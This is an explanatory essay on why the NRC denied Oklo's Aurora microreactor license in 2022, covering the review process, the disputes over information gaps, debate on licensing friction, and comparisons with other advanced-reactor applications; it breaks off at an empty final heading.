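# The NRC's 2022 denial of Oklo's Aurora application and its use in arguments about AI licensing

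## What Oklo applied for and how the NRC licenses a reactor

On January 6, 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors, denied an application from Oklo, a California startup, to build and operate a very small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. NRC staff wrote in the denial letter, *Oklo Inc* (2022), that Oklo had not supplied the information they needed to review the design. They made no finding on whether Aurora was safe, and the denial was without prejudice, so Oklo could apply again. Oklo was seeking the first NRC license for an advanced reactor not cooled by water, so the result looked like a test for other new designs. Wesoff, in *Nuclear startup Oklo gets thumbs-down from regulators*, called it a setback for the advanced-reactor industry. People still argue over the case, partly because the NRC is now rewriting its rules.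 *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 25 rulemakings that followed a presidential order to streamline the agency. People also cite the denial in debates about AI, as a warning of what might happen to newcomers if governments licensed advanced AI systems.

### The regulator and the burden of proof

From 1954 to 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1955, one of its commissioners feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". But critics in the 1960s charged that the agency's rules on reactor safety, plant siting and radiation were too weak, according to the NRC's *Our History*.

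Longstreth and colleagues describe an early case that shows why the double role caused trouble. In 1956 the agency's chair told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking of Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, although the safety review was still going on. The agency granted the construction permit even though its advisory committee had found "insufficient information" to conclude that the reactor could operate safely. Some years later, after Fermi 1 reached full power, a fault in its cooling system melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies, but no radiation escaped. Utilities had complaints too, because the average wait for a construction license rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970.

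By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote it and regulate its safety, and Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. It gave promotion to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025), and regulation of civilian safety to the NRC, which opened in January 1975. Oklo dealt with both the Department of Energy, which let it use a site at Idaho National Laboratory and gave it access to fuel there, and the NRC, which had to decide whether the reactor would be safe enough to run.

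The applicant has to make that case. In licensing hearings, the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof* places the burden on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. The staff's review works the same way in practice. A company must file enough information for the NRC to reach a conclusion on every safety matter it has to settle before issuing a license, and the NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public. If the evidence is missing, the application fails, even if the reactor would in fact have been safe. NRC staff do not have to show that the reactor is dangerous. This is precautionary licensing, in which an activity is forbidden until its developer has shown a regulator that it is safe enough.

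### The path of a combined license

Oklo applied for a combined license, which permits both building and operating a reactor under Part 52 of the NRC's rules. An applicant can shorten the work by referring to an NRC-certified standard design. Oklo had no certified design, so it filed what the NRC calls a custom application. *Emergency Petition* (Curran, 2020), a filing for 28 environmental and civic groups that objected to the NRC's handling of the case, quotes the staff's definition, under which such an application must contain everything a design certification would, plus all the safety and environmental information about the site.

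The licensing process usually starts with pre-application talks, in which a company presents parts of its design and NRC staff respond. Oklo's talks began in November 2016 and covered subjects including the reactor core, risk analysis, security and emergency planning. Staff can also check a draft application for missing information, which is called a readiness assessment. The NRC carried one out for a later Oklo project in 2025.

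Once the company files, NRC staff decide whether to docket the application, which means formally accepting it for detailed technical review. They check whether it has enough information, in scope and depth, for them to finish the review in a predictable time. Docketing does not signal approval, as the NRC (2020) noted when it announced that it had accepted the Aurora application. After docketing, the NRC publishes a notice, and anyone who wants a hearing then has 60 days to request one, with specific objections and supporting documents.

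During the technical review, NRC staff have two main ways to clarify an application. They can send a request for additional information (RAI), a formal written question that the applicant must answer, normally within 30 days. The NRC may deny an application solely because the applicant did not answer. Staff can also conduct an audit, in which they read the company's internal calculations and documents and discuss them with its engineers. An audit helps staff understand the design and work out what else the company needs to file formally. After the review, the NRC makes its safety and environmental findings and grants or denies the license. Its generic schedule for the safety review of an application like Oklo's is 36 months, in line with the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, a 2019 law intended to help advanced reactors through licensing.

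A company can also submit part of its case separately as a topical report, which describes a method for the NRC to approve so that later applications can rely on it. The staff check that the report is complete before they review its technical content. The completeness check typically takes 30 to 60 days, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulatory progress for Oklo*, which describes a recent case that took 15. A topical report saves work if a company plans to build many similar plants, because the NRC does not have to review the same method each time. The method has to be specific enough for someone else to apply, since later applications will reuse it.

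### Oklo and the Aurora of 2020

Jacob DeWitte and Caroline Cochran, who had both studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded Oklo in 2013. MIT News' *Commercializing next-generation nuclear energy technology* describes a company that followed the Silicon Valley pattern by going through the Y Combinator startup program, raising small rounds of venture capital, avoiding government grants and continually revising its design. Oklo was tiny for a nuclear developer, with a staff of 22 in 2021, according to NBC Chicago.

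The reactor was also tiny. Aurora would have produced 4 megawatts of heat and about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, while American nuclear plants produce hundreds of megawatts. Oklo's *Final Safety Analysis Report* (2020), the part of the application that argues the reactor is safe, notes that one fuel assembly at the Diablo Canyon plant in California gives about four times as much power as the whole Aurora core. Aurora was a fast reactor, meaning it had no water or other material to slow the neutrons that split the uranium. Its metal fuel, recovered from an experimental reactor that closed in 1994, had a higher share of the easily split uranium-235 than ordinary reactor fuel. Oklo planned to run the plant for 20 years without refueling and without operators or guards on site.

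Conventional nuclear plants pump water through the core to carry off heat. Aurora was designed to use heat pipes, which are sealed tubes containing a little fluid that evaporates at the hot end, condenses at the cool end and flows back, moving heat without pumps or valves. Oklo told NRC staff in 2019 that about a hundred independent paths of this kind would carry heat out of the core. Nuclear fuel also keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, which is a central safety problem in large plants. Oklo calculated that Aurora would still produce 153 kilowatts half a minute after shutdown but only 21 kilowatts a day later, inside a module with tens of tons of metal to absorb the heat. It concluded that the heat could escape to the surroundings even if the rest of the plant stopped working.

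If that is right, many NRC requirements address dangers that Aurora did not have. By Curran's count, Oklo listed more than 40 of them as not applicable. The staff responded in November 2020 in the NRC's *Oklo Step 1 Technical Review of Key Safety and Design Aspect Activities* (2020). They agreed that some provisions did not apply, such as one on severe accidents in water-cooled reactors. Another six applied to every reactor as written but relied on technical standards meant only for water-cooled ones, for instance on containment leak tests, and the staff said they would work out those exemptions themselves. They found that 14 other provisions did apply, including those on fire protection, emergency plans, physical security and aircraft impact, and that Oklo would have to comply or ask for an exemption.

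The list reflected a disagreement between Oklo and the NRC staff about how to read a rule. Oklo held that a rule applies only where the assumptions behind it hold. The staff followed the plain wording, so a rule applied to Aurora unless it named a different reactor type or set a condition that Aurora did not meet. The six provisions that needed exemptions suggest Oklo was right that some rules did not fit its design. But under the staff's reading, Oklo could still seek exemptions if it gave reasons that the NRC could check.

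### The two questions that set the size of the review

How much of the plant the NRC had to examine closely depended mainly on two linked questions. The first was what the maximum credible accident would be, meaning the worst accident judged plausible for the design, against which its safety is assessed. The second was safety classification, or which structures, systems and components must meet strict standards because safety depends on them.

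In a hypothetical reactor with one cooling pump, safety depends on the pump if its failure could let the fuel overheat until radioactive material escapes. The owner then has to buy the pump under a strict quality program, test it regularly and perhaps install a second one with its own emergency power. If the designers can prove that with the pump stopped the heat would escape through the surrounding metal and no radioactive material would be released, the pump is ordinary industrial equipment, and reviewers can skip most questions about its backup, power supply and maintenance. Similarly, if no plausible accident at the whole plant releases radiation, few parts need the strictest standards and the review is short. But if the designers have overlooked a plausible accident, every decision that relies on their analysis may be wrong.

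Oklo's engineers reviewed 36 external hazards and the accidents known from other kinds of reactor, looking for the worst outcome that a single credible failure, or several failures with a common cause, could produce. They identified this as the loss of all heat removal through the power conversion system, and concluded that no credible accident at the site would release radioactive material. Oklo therefore held that Aurora needed no equipment in the strict safety category to control the chain reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material.

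Oklo reminded the staff that the idea of a maximum credible accident was some 70 years old, but the company's way of choosing the accident was new and depended heavily on the meaning of "credible". In a request for additional information (RAI), the staff asked Oklo to give a numerical threshold if it was excluding events because they were too rare. They also asked what equipment had to work for an event to be excluded. If an accident is ruled out only because a shutdown rod can be trusted to drop into the core, for example, then safety depends on that rod. Oklo replied that credibility depends on whether something is "physically, fundamentally, or mechanistically possible". That definition avoids arguments about probability, but it requires the applicant to explain in physical terms why each excluded event cannot happen.

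### The two-step review of June 2020

Oklo filed its application on March 11, 2020. Its executives, DeWitte, Cochran and Renner, had agreed with the staff that the acceptance review might take up to 90 days, because the application had a new structure. On June 5 the staff docketed it, although they had found so many gaps that they could not draw up a full schedule. To deal with the gaps they devised a review in two steps. In Step 1, which they expected to take five months, they would settle four issues with Oklo through public meetings, audits and RAIs:

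- the maximum credible accident;
- the safety classification of the plant's parts;
- the scope of the quality assurance program;
- which regulations applied.

Step 2 would be the detailed technical review, and its scope and schedule would depend on the answers. The staff still aimed to finish the safety review within the generic 36-month schedule.

This was a departure from normal practice. When NRC staff find significant gaps in an application, they usually send the applicant a letter listing them and hold off docketing. If the applicant can fill the gaps soon, the application may remain "tendered," generally for no more than six months. If not, the applicant gets the chance to withdraw. The staff can also weigh other circumstances, and they did so here. In the acceptance letter, they described Aurora as a first-of-a-kind design with little precedent and cited the national interest in innovation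 and the hope that early acceptance would make the review more efficient. They also had little recent practice with combined licenses. Power Magazine's *NRC Accepts Crucial Advanced Nuclear Applications from Centrus, Oklo* noted that Oklo's was the first combined license application since 2009 and called the speed of the acceptance remarkable.

Curran asked the commissioners in July 2020 to revoke the docketing, but the application stayed on the docket. Her clients objected that they had 60 days to raise specific disputes with an application whose central parts Oklo had not yet supplied. They also objected that the 2019 law required the NRC to help advanced reactors within its existing rules, which call for a complete application. The first objection is hard to answer, because the NRC's public hearing notice did not mention the missing parts. The staff could answer the second by pointing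 to their discretion over docketing.

The exception gave Oklo much more time and the standing of an accepted applicant, but it also meant the case would end in a formal denial if the company never supplied the missing information. An undocketed application would generally have had no more than six months to fill its gaps. The staff planned five months for Step 1, but according to the NRC's denial letter, they extended it in November 2020. It was still open when they denied the application 19 months after docketing it.

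## Why the application was denied and who was at fault

The NRC denied Oklo's application under 10 CFR 2.108, which it can use when an applicant has not supplied information that staff asked for after docketing the application. People easily confuse this kind of denial with a finding, after a full review, that a design is unsafe, or with a refusal to docket a newly filed application because it is incomplete. Andrea Veil, who directed the agency's reactor office, wrote in the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) that the decision was "not a determination on the safety, security, or merits of the application".

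The rule allows a denial when an applicant "fails to respond" to an RAI in time. Oklo had responded to its RAIs, so the dispute was over whether an insufficient answer counts as a failure to respond. The NRC took the view that it does, while Oklo's public defense relied on the opposite reading. In its Federal Register notice of the denial, *Oklo Aurora Combined License Application Idaho National Laboratory* (2022), the NRC said that Oklo had not given "sufficient information" within the time allowed or at any point since.

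### From the August meetings to the November letter

NRC staff wanted to start public meetings in early July 2020, but Oklo could not attend until August 4 and 5. There the staff asked how Oklo had arrived at its maximum credible accident, and why it believed Aurora needed no safety-related equipment. By the NRC's account, Oklo described its method much as it had in the application and did not add the technical detail the staff were seeking. The staff sent requests for additional information (RAIs) between September 18 and 23. In early October they opened two audits, in which they read Oklo's internal documents on how it had narrowed down the list of accidents. Oklo answered the RAIs on October 30.

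The staff replied on November 17, in the NRC's *Oklo Power LLC Extension of Step 1 Technical Review* (2020). They wrote that they now understood what Oklo meant by "credible" and how it had picked its accident, but that they still could not define the scope of a full review. This letter is the best guide to what was missing, because its objections are specific to Aurora. Oklo had not supplied a systematic search for events that could start an accident, especially events involving parts unique to its design. The staff named several accepted ways to do one, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a plant could fail and what would happen as a result. Oklo had also not explained how it decided that a failure was "not mechanistically possible", or why it treated only accidents with a single starting event as credible.

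Another gap was in the fuel data. Oklo assumed that the fuel would retain all its fission products, the radioactive fragments left when atoms split, both in normal operation and in accidents. The staff asked for data to support this assumption, citing published measurements from Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, the closed Idaho reactor whose fuel Oklo meant to reuse. Those measurements appeared to show some release from the metal once about 1 percent of its heavy atoms had split. The assumption mattered because Oklo's claim that no accident would release radioactivity was the basis for its requests for emergency planning exemptions and for part of the environmental review.

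Oklo had classified a function or feature as safety-related only if the plant needed it to keep offsite radiation doses within the legal limit. Oklo expected no release, so nothing met this definition. The staff asked for the analysis behind this narrow definition. They also asked how Oklo would ensure the quality of parts when it had not committed to any established codes for design and construction.

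Two of the four Step 1 issues, the maximum credible accident and safety classification, therefore stayed open. The staff had closed the question of which regulations applied, and they made quality assurance part of the classification issue. They extended Step 1 without setting a new end date and told Oklo they were preparing more requests for additional information.

### The pause and the topical reports

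On December 2, Oklo asked the staff to pause the review and stop preparing RAIs. After discussing next steps with NRC managers in early 2021, it decided to answer the open questions in two topical reports, which it filed on July 2. One described its method for choosing a maximum credible accident, and the other described what it called a performance-based licensing methodology, which included safety classification. Oklo wrote in the cover letter that the reports would support "alignment and mutual understanding" on Aurora and could also help license later reactors.

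Those two aims were hard to combine because the staff needed facts about one small reactor in Idaho, and Oklo sent them general methods that left many of those facts for later users to supply. On August 5, the NRC's project manager, Jan Mazza, told Oklo that neither report was complete enough for a technical review to begin. As Mazza explained in *Completeness determination for Topical Report Oklo-2021-R19-NP* (2021), the staff had checked only whether there was enough information to start, not whether the information was correct.

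The staff listed five gaps in the accident report and three in the licensing report. They called the contents "conceptual", meaning that Oklo had described what a good analysis should achieve without giving steps that someone else could repeat. They held three public meetings in September to explain what they needed. Oklo sent a revised accident report on October 5. In the accompanying letter, *Maximum Credible Accident Methodology Topical Report* (2021), Oklo's director of regulatory affairs, Ross Moore, answered the five points one by one. The staff gave their decision on January 6, 2022, in the NRC's *Topical Report Completeness Determination*.

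| What the staff asked for in August | What Oklo added in October | Staff's view in January |
|---|---|---|
| Which regulations the method satisfies | A section on the regulations | Not among the remaining gaps |
| Steps for a systematic search for hazards and accidents | A discussion of possible tools, with the choice left to each applicant | Still missing |
| Ways to allow for uncertainty about new safety features | Advice to consider uncertainty and repeat the analysis | Still missing |
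| Who should do the search, with what information and records | A reference to each applicant's quality assurance program | Still missing |
| How to use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are | A clarification that applicants may use it but need not | Not among the remaining gaps |

Oklo had left out the details on purpose. Moore wrote that the method "does not prescribe the specific details of its implementation" because each type of reactor might need to apply it differently, and that applicants would have to justify their choices in their own license applications. That might be a sensible way to write general guidance, but Oklo already had an application before the NRC, and the staff had been asking for that justification since 2020. Oklo also relied on a quality assurance program to fill the fourth gap, even though the staff had warned it in September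 2021 that such a program alone did not seem specific enough.

Oklo filed a revised licensing report on October 19, but the NRC found all three gaps still open. The regulations require evidence from analysis, testing or experience that a new kind of safety feature works, but Oklo proposed to rely on "programmatic controls", procedures for checking, for example, that a plant matches its design. Oklo also didn't explain why equipment needed to shut down the reactor should not count as safety-related, although the NRC's definition includes such equipment.

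The NRC rejected both reports and denied the whole application on the same day. In the agency's press release (NRC, 2022), Veil noted that Oklo had applied "almost 22 months ago".

### Oklo's account

After the denial, Oklo said in a statement quoted by Wesoff that it had "responded to every request for information" and had last heard from the NRC that its information was helpful. The claim about responding is true but incomplete. Oklo answered the only round of formal RAIs six weeks after the first arrived, and the NRC objected to the content of the answers. (Energy Central (2022) counts three rounds, apparently by including the exchanges over the topical reports.) There was only one round because Oklo asked the staff to stop preparing the next. The company had also known since November 2020 why the staff thought its answers fell short.

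Oklo's founders also complained of poor communication. In Morning Consult's *Following NRC Denial, Oklo Says It Plans to Promptly Resubmit* (2022), DeWitte said that the NRC had seemed enthusiastic about both the topical reports and the application at a meeting in November 2021. The NRC replied that it had described the gaps in writing in June 2020, November 2020 and August 2021, as well as in meetings. Both accounts could be accurate. The denial letter describes no exchange with Oklo in the 11 weeks between the last revised report and the denial. If the staff sounded encouraging in November, Oklo may well have expected another list of gaps rather than a denial, although the grounds for the denial should not have surprised it.

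Cochran suggested that the pandemic played a part. Oklo had applied days before the country locked down. Its engineers had planned to work through simulations in person with the NRC's, but they met over Zoom instead. This probably made a new method harder to explain, though it did not always slow the review. After an audit on heat transfer in 2020, NRC staff reported that they had needed much less meeting time than planned because of "efficient communication" with Oklo.

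Oklo made more concrete complaints while the review was still open. It told the NRC that it had not received a plan for Step 1 until August 27, 12 weeks after docketing (Oklo, 2020). It also objected that the audit to determine which regulations applied was a single one-hour meeting that covered only a handful of the 24 topics Oklo had proposed. If so, the staff gave little time to a question they had called important. But they closed that question in November 2020, and it was not a reason for the denial.

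Some of Oklo's supporters blame the rules. According to the DC Journal, the application failed because of "outdated government approval processes", not the technology. DeWitte made a milder version of this argument in Reuters Events' *Oklo’s rejected license application a bump in the road, say founders*, saying that most of the conversation about a small, simple reactor had been "caught up in the procedural aspects". But the fuel question is hard to call procedural. Whether metal fuel leaks fission products is a matter of physics, and the claim that Aurora could not release radioactivity depended on the answer.

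The NRC staff repeatedly called Oklo's approach novel, but they used the word to explain why they had to understand the approach before spending time on the rest of the review, not as a reason to refuse it. In November 2020 they told Oklo that it could propose other approaches if it justified them. When they rejected the topical reports, they added that the decision "does not convey any findings related to the general acceptability of the methodologies", as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International.

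A more familiar method was also available. Oklo had tried an early version of the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry method for choosing which accidents to analyze and classifying equipment in reactors not cooled by water, but it based its application on its own method. However, the NRC did not formally endorse the industry method until June 2020, three months after Oklo applied.

One part of the January decision does help Oklo's case. In the form on the licensing report, the staff judged Oklo's method as well as the report's completeness, writing that relying only on programmatic controls does not provide "a sufficient safety basis" for approving a design. This suggests that Oklo would have had to change this part of its approach even if it had written a fuller report.

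Oklo could contest the denial by demanding a hearing by February 10, 2022. The demand had to identify statements already on the docket that answered the RAIs, so a hearing would have tested Oklo's claim to the press that it had supplied the information. Oklo seems not to have requested one. The NRC's *Combined License Application Documents for Aurora*, a dated list of filings, includes no hearing demand, and its latest entry is the denial, marked "No further action". This leaves Oklo's claim without an independent test, but it doesn't prove that Oklo lacked an answer, since a startup that hopes to apply again has good reasons not to fight its regulator.

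Oklo's founders said they would resubmit promptly, and they expected to lose a few months and still run Aurora by 2025. NRC staff later noted that the company had not yet submitted a second application for the reactor. If the missing analysis had been ready in January 2022, Oklo could have refiled quickly, though it may have had business reasons to wait.

### What officials told Bloomberg

*The Risky Movement to Make America Nuclear Again* (Riley, 2025), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation published in October 2025, gives a fuller account of the staff's safety concerns. It draws on NRC documents and on four officials who discussed the application. The staff had identified several accident scenarios that Oklo did not appear to have considered. A sudden leak might make pipes whip about and wreck important systems. Seals on the reactor capsule might fail and open a path for radiation to escape.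 Flooding inside the capsule might be "a potential criticality issue", meaning it could set off an uncontrolled chain reaction. The staff raised these scenarios as questions for Oklo to answer and never found that any of the accidents would happen.

The officials said that Oklo could not provide the analysis behind many of its basic safety assumptions. One said that when NRC staff tried to check supporting files Oklo had said it had, the files were sometimes unavailable. A former senior official called Oklo "probably the worst applicant the NRC has ever had". Oklo's founders criticized the NRC. DeWitte said, "They completely screwed up." Cochran, who now uses the name Caroline DeWitte, said that by the end the agency "became kind of malicious, frankly".

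The officials and Oklo both had a stake in the story. The officials were defending the NRC's work while the Trump administration was cutting the agency's staff and trying to reduce its powers, and Oklo stood to gain from the changes. By then each founder was worth about $1.5 billion. The claim about missing analysis is the most reliable part of the officials' account, because the staff wrote much the same to Oklo in November 2020, years before that political fight. The claim about missing files comes from one unnamed person. It is consistent with the denial letter, in which the staff made the weaker claim that they could not close two audits because Oklo had not provided enough technical information. The "worst applicant" remark is an opinion, and Riley gives no comparison with other companies to check it against. Cochran's charge of malice also lacks a supporting example, and it is hard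 to reconcile with the NRC's decision to docket an application with known gaps.

### Three explanations

The case against Oklo is strong. It filed without a systematic search for accidents, or at least without showing one to the NRC. It asked the staff to stop sending questions, took seven months to reply in another form, and then left three gaps in its accident report unfixed after the staff had explained them in writing and at three meetings. According to the NRC, Oklo's years of pre-application talks helped less than they might have because the company later changed the design and did not use the staff's feedback. Most of this evidence comes from the agency that made the decision, and in places the agency overstated it. Veil wrote that the revised topical reports contained "no new substantive information", although by January the staff were no longer asking for two of the five items in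 the accident report. Still, Moore's letter confirms the main point by showing that Oklo chose not to specify how its method should work in practice.

Nucleation Capital (2022), a nuclear venture fund, blames the NRC. It argues that the agency knew the application was unusual when it accepted it, billed Oklo by the hour for 22 months and then "suddenly" changed course. The staff did know the application was unusual, but they told Oklo about the gaps on the day they docketed it, and the review was on hold for about seven of the 22 months at Oklo's request. The better criticism of the NRC is that it started the review slowly and ended it abruptly, though neither fault explains why Oklo had not supplied data on its fuel.

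A third possibility is that the NRC and Oklo had never agreed on how much evidence would be enough. Under the NRC's criteria, the staff would close the accident question when they could write a letter "documenting mutual agreement on the methodology", but this gave an applicant no way to tell how much evidence to send. The lack of precedent, which the staff had noted at docketing, made this harder to settle. Curran, arguing against the reactor in July 2020, also said that the staff had not yet developed standards for Aurora on a range of safety issues, so Oklo could not possibly have met them.

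This mismatch explains much of what went wrong in 2020, when Oklo thought it was presenting a simple reactor with a simple safety case and the NRC staff were still working out what to ask, but it explains much less of what happened in 2021. By August of that year, Oklo had two written lists of what was missing, with examples of acceptable techniques. It could have used one of those techniques on Aurora and submitted the results, or told the NRC that the request was unreasonable and explained why, but its revised reports did neither. Oklo therefore bears most of the responsibility for the denial, although the NRC made it easier for the company to misjudge what the agency would accept.

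The NRC's largest mistake may have been in how it docketed the application. It was reasonable to give a small company with an unfamiliar design more time than the usual procedure allows, but the staff did not say what evidence would complete Step 1, and they did not set another deadline when the five months ran out. This allowed Oklo to spend most of 2021 on general reports without knowing how close it was to a denial. Apparently to avoid repeating the experiment, the staff told Oklo in the denial letter that they would not docket an incomplete application if it applied again.

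## Whether the licensing process keeps out new designs

The gaps in Oklo's application explain why the NRC denied it, but they don't show whether the NRC's process also keeps out good designs. A regulator can be right about one incomplete application and still make licensing so slow and expensive that companies with safe reactors give up or never apply.

### What counts as licensing friction

Licensing friction is the delay, cost and uncertainty that an approval process imposes on an applicant, whether or not its product is safe. In dollars, it is the amount a company spends to get a reactor licensed minus the least it could spend to show a competent skeptic that the reactor is safe. Delay can be measured the same way in months. The minimum can be large for a new design, because nobody has experience operating it. A regulator can reduce friction and still get the same evidence, but if it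 reduces spending below the minimum, it accepts weaker evidence.

Oklo would have needed to know whether its metal fuel leaks fission products even if no government had asked, so that work belongs to S. Arranging an exemption from a leak test that only makes sense for water-cooled reactors is friction. Explaining a new way of choosing which accidents to analyze is partly S and partly friction, because any skeptic would want the explanation, but perhaps not as a topical report that other companies could follow. The 22-month wait was also a mix, since it included both slow starts by the NRC and the pause that Oklo requested.

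The NRC also bills applicants by the hour. In June 2020 it estimated that Step 1 would take 1,800 hours of work on safety and design and 700 on the environment. Energy Central's *NRC Denies OKLO's Application for a License* puts the total at $720,000, based on a rate of $288 an hour. That figure is a forecast, not the amount Oklo paid, and it covers only the step meant to define the full review.

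A full review costs far more. Nordhaus (2023), in *American Nuclear Energy Expansion*, told a House subcommittee that reviews can take upwards of 18,000 hours even for small reactors, and that applicants have no recourse if a review exceeds the NRC's estimate. At the rate Oklo faced, 18,000 hours would cost about $5.2 million. That is nearly $3,500 per kilowatt for the 1.5-megawatt Aurora, but less than $5 per kilowatt for a 1,100-megawatt plant. A company that sells many identical reactors can spread the cost across them, but it has to pay for the first review before it has sold any power. According to Reuters Events, Oklo had fewer than 35 employees when the NRC denied its application.

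In June 2021 Oklo asked the NRC to waive its fees for reviewing the two topical reports. It argued that the reports would be public and would help the NRC write Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. The staff's draft of Part 53 gave a leading role to probabilistic risk assessment, while Oklo's method used it only as a check on other analysis. The NRC refused the request in September. Ben Ficks, its acting chief financial officer, wrote that the staff had not asked for the reports, that they added little to what the staff already knew, and that the review was for Oklo's commercial benefit.

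Ficks had limited room to waive fees, because the 2019 law on advanced reactors requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget through them, apart from some excluded activities. But the refusal meant Oklo had to pay as if it were the only company that would benefit, while the technical staff were judging its two reports partly by whether other companies could use them. The waiver would probably have saved Oklo little, since neither report got past the completeness check.

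Uncertainty about what evidence the NRC will require may do more harm than its fees. A startup can raise money more easily for a three-year review with a known list of requirements than for one whose length depends on questions the regulator has not yet written. Oklo faced this uncertainty in Step 1, at least until the staff listed what they wanted.

### The critics' case and an engineer's reply

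In *Can America get to yes on a new reactor design?*, published in Slow Boring after the denial, Matthew Yglesias wrote that the NRC has "no track record of yes". He worried that something is always unknown about a reactor nobody has built, so a regulator without a clear list of requirements or a successful precedent can always ask another question. He also wanted the NRC to weigh the risks of nuclear power against those of burning fossil fuels. He counted 13 deaths in accidents at American nuclear plants, most of them ordinary workplace accidents, against more than 100,000 premature deaths from air pollution every year.

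The comparison is reasonable, though the pollution figure includes cars and other sources that reactors would not replace. It also supports Oklo's case less than it seems to. A regulator that weighs risks against benefits may accept a higher risk, but it still has to estimate that risk, which is hard without a systematic search for possible accidents. Yglesias wrote that he was not fit to judge the engineering, and that if Oklo cleared up the NRC's questions within six months, "then that's fine".

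Nordhaus, who founded the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, put more weight on the NRC's incentives. In his account, the agency considers the harm a reactor might do but not the harm of not building it, so it pushes risk toward zero whatever the cost. Yglesias traced this to Congress, which he wrote gave the NRC a pure safety mandate in 1974. Nordhaus, whose father helped draft the 1974 law, called that a myth and blamed the agency for reading its mission too narrowly. If Yglesias is right, the NRC was following its mandate and only Congress can change that, whereas on Nordhaus's reading the commissioners could have changed course themselves.

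In *NRC's Rejection Of Oklo Application Shows US Is Miles Behind China*, Bryce blamed "bureaucratic inertia" for keeping American companies from even getting started. China had moved faster. By Nordhaus's count, it had more than 20 reactors under construction in 2023 and had brought several new designs into commercial use. But the gap cannot show how much of the American delay comes from licensing, because China also has state-owned builders, state finance and steady orders. It also has no bearing on whether Oklo's application was complete.

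Joe Williams, a retired nuclear engineer with nearly 30 years at the NRC, answered Yglesias in a comment that a friend posted on Slow Boring. Williams had once worked in the branch that managed Oklo's project, and disclosed that he had briefly consulted for the company after retiring. He pointed out that the NRC received no new license applications for about 30 years, until 2008. It then approved several projects, but companies abandoned many of them because forecasts of electricity demand fell after the recession. He attributed the failure of another, in South Carolina, to late design work and poor management. He thought nuclear advocates had made the NRC a scapegoat for decades, but added that the agency had "considerable flaws".

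Williams also wrote that Oklo's was the only application yet submitted for a reactor not cooled by water. That was slightly wrong, because Kairos Power had applied a few months earlier to build a test reactor of this kind, but Oklo's was the only such application for a commercial plant. His main point, that an agency cannot approve designs nobody submits, is correct, but the NRC's review process may be partly responsible for the lack of applications. If companies expect a long and costly review, some will never apply.

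Yglesias claimed that the NRC had never approved a reactor that was then built. When he wrote, this was true of reactors whose licensing had begun under the NRC. The agency had licensed two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but he doubted that the owners would finish them. His claim became outdated when Vogtle 3 began commercial operation in July 2023, and Vogtle 4 followed in April 2024. Nordhaus called them the first new designs licensed by the NRC to enter commercial service, a decade late and billions of dollars over budget. Both are large water-cooled reactors owned by established utilities, so their completion is weak evidence of how a startup with an unfamiliar design would fare.

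### Other new designs before the same regulator

Better evidence comes from companies that took new designs to the NRC at about the same time as Oklo or soon after.

| Reactor | What the company sought | Applied | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale's first design, cooled by water | Design certification | December 2016 | Certified January 2023 | About 6 years |
| Oklo's Aurora, with heat pipes | Combined license | March 2020 | Denied January 2022 | 22 months |
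| Kairos's Hermes, cooled by molten salt | Construction permit for a test reactor | Autumn 2021 | Approved December 2023 | About 26 months |
| TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, cooled by sodium | Construction permit | March 2024 | Approved March 2026 | About 2 years |
| X-energy's Long Mott plant, cooled by gas | Construction permit | March 2025 | Approved November 2026 | About 19 months |

The approvals are strong evidence that the NRC can approve an unfamiliar reactor. NRC (2026) counted Long Mott's construction permit as the third for an advanced reactor that year. Hermes is the most useful comparison for Oklo, because the NRC began reviewing it while Oklo's case was still open and approved it before the main reforms. Kairos had also built its safety case around a single severe accident. It assumed that radioactive material would escape and calculated that the dose would stay within the limits,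 whereas Oklo argued that no credible accident would release any. The staff could check Kairos's calculation without first agreeing that every other accident was impossible.

Kairos also prepared differently from Oklo, sending the NRC topical reports on matters such as its fuel and coolant for about three years before it applied. Oklo's talks with the NRC had gone on for longer, but the NRC said they touched only lightly on the two issues that later led it to deny the application.

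The applications in the table are not directly comparable, however. A construction permit rests on a preliminary safety analysis and lets a company build a reactor but not operate it. Kairos, TerraPower and X-energy still have to get operating licenses, and the NRC can leave some questions about the final design until then. Oklo applied for a combined license, the route that required the most evidence up front, for a reactor with little precedent. A construction permit would have given it more time to finish the design, though it would still have needed a credible account of the possible accidents.

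Money is another difference. The Department of Energy offered Kairos up to $303 million for Hermes and TerraPower up to about $2 billion for its plant, and it supports Long Mott through the same program. *Nuclear startup Oklo returns to NRC after rare rejection* (Camacho, 2025) lists Google as a partner of Kairos, Amazon as an investor in X-energy and Bill Gates as TerraPower's founder. NuScale, which also had federal support, said it spent more than $500 million developing its design and getting it certified. Oklo announced its 2020 application as the first privately funded one for a commercial advanced reactor. The companies that got through could therefore afford long reviews, and their success doesn't show how many poorer ones gave up. The evidence fits a process that new designs can pass if their developers have a lot of money, and needing that money is still a barrier to entry.

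A license does not guarantee that a plant will be built. NuScale and a group of Utah utilities canceled their planned Idaho plant in November 2023, after costs rose and too few buyers signed up. Dow, the chemical company that would host Long Mott, has not decided whether to build it and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

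### Oklo after 2022

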